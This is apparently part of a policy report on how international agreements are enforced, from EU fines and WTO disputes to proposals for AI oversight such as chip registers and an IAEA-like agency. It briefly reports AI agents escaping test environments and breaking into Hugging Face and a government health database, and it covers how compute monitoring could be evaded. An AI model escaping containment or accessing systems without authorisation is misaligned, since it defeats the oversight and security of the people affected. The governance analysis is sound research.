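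Members of the European Union (EU) have accepted much stronger enforcement. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can take a member to the EU's Court of Justice, whose judgments are binding. Since 1993 the Court has been able to fine a state that ignores a judgment. The British government, usually protective of its sovereignty, proposed the fines because it believed Britain applied EU rules more faithfully than some other members.

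The Court imposed its first such fine in July 2000, charging Greece €20,000 a day over a toxic waste dump in Crete. Greece closed the dump the next year after paying €5.4 million. The Court has fined large states too. In 2005 it fined France €20 million, plus more for each further six months of delay, for letting its fishing industry sell undersized fish.

Some governments have refused to pay. In October 2021 the Court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a disciplinary body for judges, and in 2024 it fined Hungary €200 million over its asylum rules. The Commission deducted the money from EU funds it owed them. WHO could not do the same for the $260 million that the United States left unpaid, because it had no American money to withhold.

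Collecting a fine does not guarantee compliance. Poland's fines passed €500 million, but its dispute with the EU over its courts continued until a new government took office in December 2023. The EU's most severe political penalty, suspending a member's voting rights, requires all the other governments to agree that the member has seriously breached the EU's values. Poland and Hungary promised for years to protect each other from this penalty.

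EU members accepted fines after four decades under a common court, and in return for benefits they would not easily give up, including a shared market and, for poorer members, large subsidies. They can still leave, as Britain did in 2020, but they would lose far more than by quitting WHO. Italy therefore has more to fear from the EU than from ITU over its radio interference.

### The trade court without judges

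The World Trade Organization (WTO) began in 1995 with an unusually strong system for settling disputes. A panel ruled on a complaint, and the losing state could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges. Their decision took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. If the loser did not comply, the winner could raise tariffs on the loser's goods enough to match the harm.

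This worked even against the most powerful member. In March 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel. After the United States lost its appeal in November 2003, the EU prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including products from politically important states. President George W. Bush removed the steel tariffs that December.

The penalty had two limits. The United States paid nothing for the 21 months its tariffs were in place, because WTO penalties do not cover past harm. Iklé saw this weakness in responses that only restore the earlier position. A penalty also has less effect when the country imposing it has a small market. In 2007 the WTO allowed Antigua and Barbuda to withhold up to $21 million a year in trade rights from the United States in a dispute over online gambling. The United States could easily absorb the loss, and years later the two governments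 still had not settled.

American governments of both parties came to believe that the judges on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body were inventing obligations, especially ones that limited American duties on unfairly cheap imports. The United States blocked new appointments, which require every member's consent, and in December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three judges it needs to hear an appeal. A state that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to a body with no judges. Indonesia did this in 2022 over its ban on exporting nickel ore, and the United States did it in January 2023 over its steel and aluminium tariffs.

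The American objection has some merit, because governments can change the treaty only by consensus and so cannot easily correct a judge's reading of it. But refusing to appoint judges also protected the United States from rulings it would otherwise have had to obey. The EU, China and others created a substitute appeal system in 2020, and more than 50 WTO members have joined. It applies only to disputes between those members, so it cannot bind the United States, which has not joined.

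Powerful states can accept enforcement while they expect to win more cases than they lose, then withdraw their support later. If the system needs their consent to replace its judges, they can easily disable it by withholding that consent, without leaving the treaty.

### Trade limits on outsiders

The 1987 Montreal Protocol did better than the compliance trilemma suggests. It required states to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every UN member has joined, and the protocol's 198 parties have phased out about 98 per cent of these substances.

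Part of the explanation is that members had to stop trading CFCs with non-members, unless those states could show that they were following the limits anyway. Later restrictions covered products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country could therefore lose export markets by refusing to join, and the threat grew with each new member.

Suppose joining a treaty costs a country 6, and staying out costs it 0.1 in lost trade with each member. If the treaty has 40 members, staying out costs 4, so the country does not join. If it has 70, staying out costs 7, so joining is cheaper. South Korea, which had its own CFC industry and exported many refrigerators and cars, joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it followed the protocol's limits to protect its trade.

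Other factors helped the trade limits work. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply and money from a special fund, which addressed their complaint that richer countries had caused most of the damage. Chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs, and the United States expected to gain more from fewer skin cancers than it would spend on the switch.

The parties have mostly helped members that fall behind, keeping restrictions in reserve. In 1995 Russia said it could not meet the deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties put conditions on its financial help and limited its exports of the chemicals, despite its objections. Donors then paid to close the factories, and production ended in 2000.

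Monitoring also draws on scientific measurements, not just governments' reports. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. In 2019 a team traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and prosecuted illegal producers, and emissions fell sharply without trade sanctions.

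## What governments have set up for AI so far

Governments have created a scientific panel and a yearly conference at the United Nations, a human rights treaty, and a new organisation in Shanghai. Britain hopes to add a compact in 2027. No AI agreement between governments has trade limits like those of the Montreal Protocol or inspectors like those of the IAEA. The European Union's AI Act is the only arrangement covering several countries that lets officials fine a developer.

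| Arrangement | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody | Nobody; the panel assesses existing research | There is no rule to break |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it | Each state's own oversight body; the parties, using each other's reports | Discussion among the parties |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | States that join | No inspectors announced | No penalty announced |
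| EU AI Act | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU | The European Commission and national authorities | Fines, or removal from the EU market |
| Manchester Compact (planned) | Governments have not agreed this yet | Independent experts, under Britain's proposal | No penalty proposed |

### The UN's panel and its yearly conference

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve as individual experts and do not represent their governments. They summarise the evidence on the risks and benefits of non-military AI but may not prescribe policy. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

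CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the Global Dialogue as a meeting where governments, companies and campaigners discuss AI safety, poorer countries' lack of AI capacity, and how national rules can fit together. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in 2025 that the two bodies would give every country "a seat at the table", according to a UN transcript.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that it drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The panel presented a preliminary report there. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) adds that Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a Global Fund for AI and a network for sharing skills. These may help governments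 that want to take part, but they don't oblige other governments to do anything.

The panel could still be useful if a dispute arose over what an AI system had done. In September 2026 it published an account of how, in July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built by the American company OpenAI had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Yellow Rain affair suggests that governments are more likely to believe such an account from an international panel than from a rival's intelligence service. But the panel has no right to demand a company's records, so it depends on what companies and outside investigators choose to release.

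Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped negotiate both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the only scheduled chance to strengthen them is a review in 2027 or 2028. Nighat Dad, a digital rights lawyer quoted in the same article, thinks only the leading AI developers and their home governments can slow the technology down.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty requires parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout its use. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed that day. Canada and Japan signed later. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. A year after it opened, more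 than a dozen governments had signed and none had ratified.

The treaty has large exemptions. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, and it does not cover national defence. For private companies, a government may either apply the treaty's own rules or take "other appropriate measures", which it largely chooses. The treaty also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so a government could dispute whether the treaty would have covered it.

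Each party must report on what it has done within two years of joining, and must have an effective oversight body at home. The parties meet to discuss how the treaty is working, and they settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they agree on. No party can take another to court under the treaty, and any party can leave on about three months' notice. This is close to the managerial approach that Chayes and Chayes preferred, but it lacks the funding for poorer members that helped the Montreal Protocol.

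### An organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The United States, Canada and the countries of western Europe are not on that list.

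The World AI Cooperation Organization will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists its aims as promoting cooperation and global governance, and making sure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Those aims are too broad for anyone to recognise a breach. Xinhua's account mentions no inspections, complaints procedure or penalties.

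The organisation's members could add duties later, as WHO's members did when they adopted detailed outbreak rules under a general health constitution. For now its main effect is probably diplomatic. It gives China a base from which to propose standards and offer technology to countries that feel left out of American and European arrangements. But the United States, where several leading developers are based, has not signed, so any rule the organisation adopted would not apply to much of the technology it was meant to govern.

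### The EU's fines

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to any company that puts an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A company that uses AI in a banned way, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them unfairly as a result, can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent.

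Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and order the company to restrict or withdraw it.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion that released a model before finishing the required tests would face a fine of at most €600 million. If the developer put the chance of that fine at 30 per cent, its expected loss would be €180 million, so an early release would pay if it brought in more than that. An order to withdraw the model could cost far more, because the developer would lose its European customers.

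The Act therefore works much like the EU's list of banned airlines. It has a similar weakness, in that a company can avoid the rules by staying out of the market. Meta did this in 2024 when it withheld some new models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation. The Act does not cover military or national security uses. It may also not cover a model that a developer uses only internally, even though such a model could escape the developer's control.

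The Act does not bind foreign governments, but they can pressure the EU over it. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. The EU can fine an American developer without the US government's consent, but it then has to consider how that government might retaliate against European exporters.

### What the companies asked the Security Council for

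On 23 September 2026, France, as president of the UN Security Council, held a meeting on frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

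Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, head of its competitor Anthropic, both asked for international rules. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing warnings. Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026) explains that the standards would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance.

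Amodei asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to check that others keep their commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans biological weapons, however a state develops them, but it has no inspectors. Amodei's ban would therefore add little unless governments also agreed to verification.

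Two other speakers wanted more openness. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested making companies share the full records of what their agents did. Sharing them would make it much harder for a company to play down an incident, but could also show attackers how a successful break-in worked.

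None of these requests included a penalty for governments that break the rules. If granted, they would provide clearer obligations and better detection, the first two of the five steps needed to enforce a rule between states.

The executives had mixed motives. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals, so it has good reason to want a rule that slows everyone. Established companies can also afford tests that small competitors cannot, although Altman said the standards should not protect incumbents. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace.

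France argued that AI belonged before the UN Security Council because it makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons easier to obtain. The Council could in theory treat a reckless AI project as a threat to peace and impose sanctions, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto such a decision.

### The American refusal

Speaking for the United States, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the US mission's statement, quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he added that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global structure.

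Rejecting global governance of AI was settled US policy. In February 2026, Kratsios spoke in New Delhi about "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he argued there that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

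The complaint about central control resembles the one Kennedy and Rubio made about WHO. It doesn't fit the proposals made to the Council well, because common tests and incident reports would leave each government in charge of its own developers. The warning about "drift" fits them better, and the United States and its allies had the same fear at the 2012 Dubai telecommunications conference. Governments did add to WHO's outbreak rules and nuclear inspectors' rights after first agreeing to them, but each state could refuse the additions.

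President Trump gave a reason closer to those heard in arms control. The day before the Council met, he told the General Assembly that the United States was "leading now over China by a lot" and would stay ahead. A country that believes it is ahead gives up more by accepting a common limit than one that is behind. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union rejected its plan for international control, which would have let the United States keep its weapons until inspection was in place.

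In 2001, American officials argued against biological weapons inspections on the grounds that inspectors would miss cheats and expose commercial secrets. They do not rely on that argument in these statements. Better verification methods would answer it, but they would do much less to persuade a government that objects to global rules in principle or thinks it can win the AI race.

The administration does accept narrower arrangements. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a limited deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union made similar agreements during the Cold War, while they were still building weapons. In 1971, for example, they promised to tell each other at once about an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Such a deal requires no outside body, and each side benefits from knowing that a frightening event was a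 mistake.

### China, Russia and countries outside the race

*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's president, Xi Jinping. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework. At the Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He criticised blocs that force others to take sides and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He also encouraged countries to promote open-source models, through which China spreads much of its own technology.

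China objects to unequal rules, as India did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese officials have reason to suspect that a safety standard written by American allies would also work as a trade barrier. But China gives up little by supporting the UN, because General Assembly resolutions on AI would not bind it and it could veto any binding resolution in the Security Council. A request for foreign experts to examine a Chinese laboratory would be harder for it to accept. China was among the countries that disputed how intrusive visits should be in the biological weapons talks of the 1990s.

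According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, Russia's representative said that people must keep control of AI, but that each state should decide on the controls for itself. He wanted any international talks to be held between governments and by consensus. Consensus would give every participant a veto, including Russia, which has lost several votes in international bodies since it invaded Ukraine.

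Most other governments have no frontier developers to protect. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate that September, up from five speeches four years earlier. Liberia's ambassador warned the Security Council against letting "today's hesitation" lead to catastrophe. In November, Pakistan told the Council that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay under human control and asked for guardrails against an AI arms race, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026).

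These countries would lose little freedom under limits on frontier models, because they do not build any. Pakistan, by contrast, never accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's limits on weapons it wanted. The Pandemic Agreement is a better guide to how poorer countries would bargain over AI. In those negotiations, they asked for vaccines in return for virus samples. They could ask for access to models and computing power in AI negotiations, but they have nothing obvious to withhold in the way they could withhold samples.

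### A White House accord and a British compact

On 29 September 2026, six days after the Council met, the White House reached an accord with six AI companies. It sets no penalty for breaking it. The Biden administration obtained similar voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023. Voluntary promises can still have some force in American law, because regulators may treat a company that breaks a public promise as deceiving its customers. But those regulators work for the government that made the accord, and other countries have no part in enforcing it.

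Britain wants something international. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the year to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
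- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first and fourth guardrails are goals that almost any government could say it had met. The second and third could become firm duties if governments agreed on what counts as an incident, how soon a developer must report it, and which experts may see an unreleased model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

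The G20 suits Britain's plan in that it includes the United States, China and the EU and is much smaller than the UN. But it normally works by consensus and has no permanent staff, inspectors or court. When the United States boycotted the 2025 G20 summit in South Africa, the other leaders adopted a declaration without it. They could adopt the Manchester Compact that way too, but the compact would then lack the support of the government with the most influence over OpenAI and Anthropic.

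Burnham's government is prepared to use penalties at home. A cybersecurity bill now before Parliament would raise the fines for providers of essential services that break the rules. It would also require providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, the same limit that WHO's rules set for reporting a dangerous outbreak.

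## An inspection agency for AI on the nuclear model

Outside the European Union, no international body has the right to inspect an AI developer. The best-known proposal for such a body is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a blog post about governing superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost every intellectual task. They wrote that any project above a certain level of capability or computing power should answer to an international authority, which could inspect it, demand audits and restrict how the developer used the resulting AI.

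Altman repeated the idea in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The same month a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). But Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, opposed global control of AI in a July interview with the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti.

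### Chips in place of uranium

Enriching uranium takes specialised equipment, such as centrifuges, and training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Few suppliers make either. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, builds a detailed scheme on this likeness:

| Nuclear rules | Proposed counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | The most advanced AI chips |
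| Enrichment plants | Data centres that train frontier models |
| The IAEA | An International AI Agency |
| The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | A Secure Chips Agreement |

Under the scheme, national law would first require any company planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations to tell its government, assess the risks beforehand and let independent experts test the model. The agency would then turn these national rules into a common standard and check that governments applied it. Like the IAEA, it would also help countries use the technology, which would give those without frontier developers a reason to join.

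The next part is a register in which each chip would have a unique number and companies would report every transfer. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, which designs most AI chips; TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them; and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which use them in large numbers. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible.

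Auditors could detect missing chips by checking a random sample instead of counting every chip. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and a developer has secretly moved 10,000 of them. A chip picked at random has a 99 per cent chance of being where it should be, so the chance that 300 randomly picked chips are all in place is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Auditors who checked 300 chips would therefore discover the diversion about 19 times in 20.

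The agency could also check chips from a distance. To confirm a chip's location, a trusted server would send it a puzzle that only that chip could answer, and time the reply. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. To find out whether a supposedly idle chip was in use, an auditor could send it a puzzle that a busy chip could not solve in time. The auditor would learn whether the chip was busy, but not what it was calculating.

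Inspectors would visit the largest data centres, mainly to check that nobody had tampered with these features. Belfield treats such visits as a distant goal, since the IAEA took more than a decade to agree on its standard inspection terms. The agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

Belfield's scheme differs in its penalty from the requests that AI companies made to the Security Council. Members would stop exporting advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country could not easily prepare by stockpiling chips, because a developer with old chips soon falls behind competitors with new ones. It could buy again once it brought its rules into compliance. This is a market-access penalty like the one in aviation, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.

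### Where the comparison breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Many of them point out that the two technologies differ in ways that could make inspections fail.

Unlike stolen plutonium, a stolen AI model can be copied without limit. Belfield proposes controlling training instead, since it needs expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity. This would work only for future models. As Hatz notes, Sastry and colleagues warned that releasing a trained model has no nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that, in December 2026, the best model anyone could download was about three months behind the best closed ones. Even if an agency prevented every theft, a dangerous ability could therefore spread within months unless the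 rules also limited what developers may publish.

Chips also give off no radiation. Inspectors can detect particles from a uranium enrichment plant, but Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concedes that AI has no obvious equivalent. Baker argues that inspectors could instead track chips from the factory, because the chip supply chain is much more concentrated than uranium's. According to Belfield, each item of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

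The largest data centres are hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the biggest one operating in September 2026 had 946 megawatts of computing equipment, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. But a forbidden project could be much smaller. About 23,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, first sold in 2022, could perform 10²⁶ calculations in 100 days at half their top speed. They would draw roughly 35 megawatts, less than a twentieth as much as the biggest site, and newer chips would need less. Inspectors would have to rely more on the register than on satellite images to find a secret project of that size.

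A register kept by the United States and its allies would also have gaps, because it would not include the AI chips that Huawei and other Chinese companies make, which are less advanced. The number of chips already in use is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total. This is a reply to people who think the agency could ignore old chips because new ones will soon outnumber them.

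Better algorithms may be the hardest problem, because they reduce the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, cite an estimate that this number falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. They propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitoring those above 10²². They would also prohibit anyone from keeping chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored site.

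The limit would become less effective as algorithms improve. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, but after two years of better algorithms, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in a little over five months. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and eventually monitor home computers. To avoid this, Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on better algorithms as well. Governments would verify compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. This would intrude on national sovereignty much more than counting chips, and a few people with a new idea would be harder to find than a warehouse of equipment.

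Another objection is that AI has many ordinary uses. Baker points out that nuclear equipment also has peaceful and military uses, which is why inspectors check how operators use it. For AI, inspectors would first have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. That distinction has become less clear because developers now get better results by letting a finished model work on a problem for longer.

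Companies also fear that inspectors would see valuable secrets. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Baker thinks engineers could develop something similar for chips, but would have to do so before governments needed it. In 2023, when the industry was much smaller, Baker estimated that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones, or less, if the rules covered only intensive training in data centres.

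The objection that private companies lead AI development seems weaker. Private companies run nuclear plants too, and a government that can license a reactor can license a data centre. The states with nuclear weapons offered to put their commercial plants under safeguards, to reassure others that inspections would not give American or British companies an advantage. Belfield expects only five to ten companies to be able to afford frontier training. So few companies would be easier to watch, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that the industry could gain too much influence over an agency.

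Finally, no event has made the danger of AI as obvious as the atomic bombings made that of nuclear weapons, and experts still disagree about when and how AI might cause a catastrophe, as *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes. Belfield hopes that tests of new models will supply evidence of the danger. Even after Hiroshima, however, the IAEA took 12 years to open, and states greatly strengthened its powers only after discovering Iraq's secret programme in 1991. The AI incidents of 2026 have had some effect, and in November the UN Secretary-General called for safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). But the United States accepts only voluntary cooperation and rejects binding rules or new international bodies, as Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* explains.

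Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even if the technologies differ. It gives researchers terms for discussing deterrence and stability, helps them learn from plans that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once considered equally ambitious ones for the atom. All of this may be true, but it is a reason to study nuclear history rather than to copy the IAEA. A plan for a similar agency depends on AI resembling nuclear technology, above all in requiring a scarce material that inspectors can count.

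Baker makes the best case that inspectors could count AI chips well enough. The strongest nuclear verification systems have no known major failures, although hardly any state has tried to cheat under the strictest IAEA rules. Earlier systems missed secret plants in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments could expand quickly after a scare, as they expanded nuclear inspections after discovering Iraq's secret plants.

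### What inspectors cannot settle

Suppose the agency works and finds a secret training run. Someone still has to decide what to do about it.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* while Iran was under attack. He argues that an AI agency would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for caring only about the facts. The IAEA largely had comparable access and a similar reputation in Iran, and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions, but Iran was bombed anyway. Inspectors cannot resolve a conflict in which one state believes a weapon would make it safer and its neighbours believe the opposite.

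Brundage may overstate how far governments agreed, since Russia and China voted against the June 2025 finding that Iran was in breach. But those votes probably reflected alliances more than doubts about the measurements, which supports the argument that good evidence does not determine how governments respond.

Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium much more easily than they could tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb. An AI agency could probably track the ten largest data centres, but would struggle to track the top thousand. It might also miss a company that quietly turned off a safety feature because the feature was slowing automated research.

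There could be even less time to respond than in the nuclear case, where the 2015 deal with Iran was meant to leave about a year. Brundage thinks some dangerous steps in AI could take hours or minutes, though nobody knows yet. It took more than three years to first bring Iran before the Security Council, and a process that slow would be useless against an AI project that finished in a month.

Brundage still supports an agency. Almost no government wants AI to escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons, so governments could agree on basic safety standards and check one another. Each would then have less reason to cut corners for fear that others were. Trust in the inspectors would matter a great deal. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests that Australia could help with verification.

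Wasil reaches a similar conclusion from three cases. A change of government in Washington did more to undo the 2015 Iran deal than any failure of inspection. Inspectors established that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons, but Russia protected it in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions, but no official international investigation followed.

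In Wasil's view, an AI agreement would have to hold only until scientists learn how to build advanced AI safely. Nobody knows how long that would take, and Wasil thinks politics and technical breakthroughs might leave them 10, 30 or 50 years. Even a ten-year agreement would be hard to sustain. Iran kept to the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal for less than four years after it took effect.

### Penalties for a great power

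The United States and China lead in AI, and each can veto any Security Council action against itself. An AI treaty could copy the provision in the Iran nuclear deal under which the old sanctions returned unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Neither country could then veto sanctions against itself. But both would have to accept the arrangement in advance, and other governments would still have to apply the sanctions to one of their largest trading partners.

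Other designs do without the Council:

| Design | Who would act against the United States or China | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold advanced chips | Countries that make chips or the machines for making them | Low |
| Let treaty members use force | Any member with enough military power | Very high |
| Put dangerous AI under one international owner | Nobody, if the great power stays outside | Depends on how others respond |
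| Threaten sabotage | The rival great power | High |
| Install shared off-switches | The rival great power | Lower, if both sides trust the switches |

Withholding chips is a weak threat against the United States, whose companies design most of them. Taiwan and the Netherlands control essential steps in production, but both rely on American military protection. China already faces restrictions on the best chips. A penalty that a country suffers anyway gives it little reason to comply, as with Iran after 2018. Belfield points out that a Secure Chips Agreement would improve on this, because a country could earn access by following the rules. But Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, because of mutual hostility, fears of Chinese spying and China's objections to the export controls.

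The countries that supply chips may also loosen their restrictions. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China one of its more powerful chips, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government that profits from sales has a motive to overlook a breach.

The chip penalty would therefore work best on countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many advanced chips but cannot make them. They might call it unfair, as India has called the NPT. Still, the penalty could stop a developer from avoiding strict rules by moving to a country with lax ones.

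### A treaty that permits air strikes

MIRI's president and its founder published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, arguing that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book's website offers a model treaty to prevent this, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would create an agency with a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the Security Council would each have a seat but no veto, so eight council members could find any of the five in breach.

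The Council could also order a challenge inspection by majority vote, and the accused country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can delay them for up to 108 hours. The draft is weaker in requiring a majority in favour, since a chemical inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council object. The inspectors would also need the accused country's approval, although the agency would keep lists of people whom governments had already accepted.

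If the Council found a breach, it could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. In an emergency, a member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could act without waiting for the Council, which would review the action later. Other members, including the target, would promise not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression.

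Leaving would not help a country escape the agreement's restrictions, because it would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips. Other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence afterwards.

The draft allows every member to enforce it, but is much less convincing about whether any would dare. A country that bombed an American or Chinese data centre would be relying on a promise not to retaliate, made by a government that had just broken its other promises. The draft would also permit attacks on countries that never joined. It cites the UN Charter's right of self-defence, but the Charter describes that right as applying "if an armed attack occurs", and states disagree about whether it also covers attacks that are only threatened.

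The draft's notes cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. But inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after those strikes, and governments that bombed a data centre could likewise lose track of a model if its owner had already copied it elsewhere.

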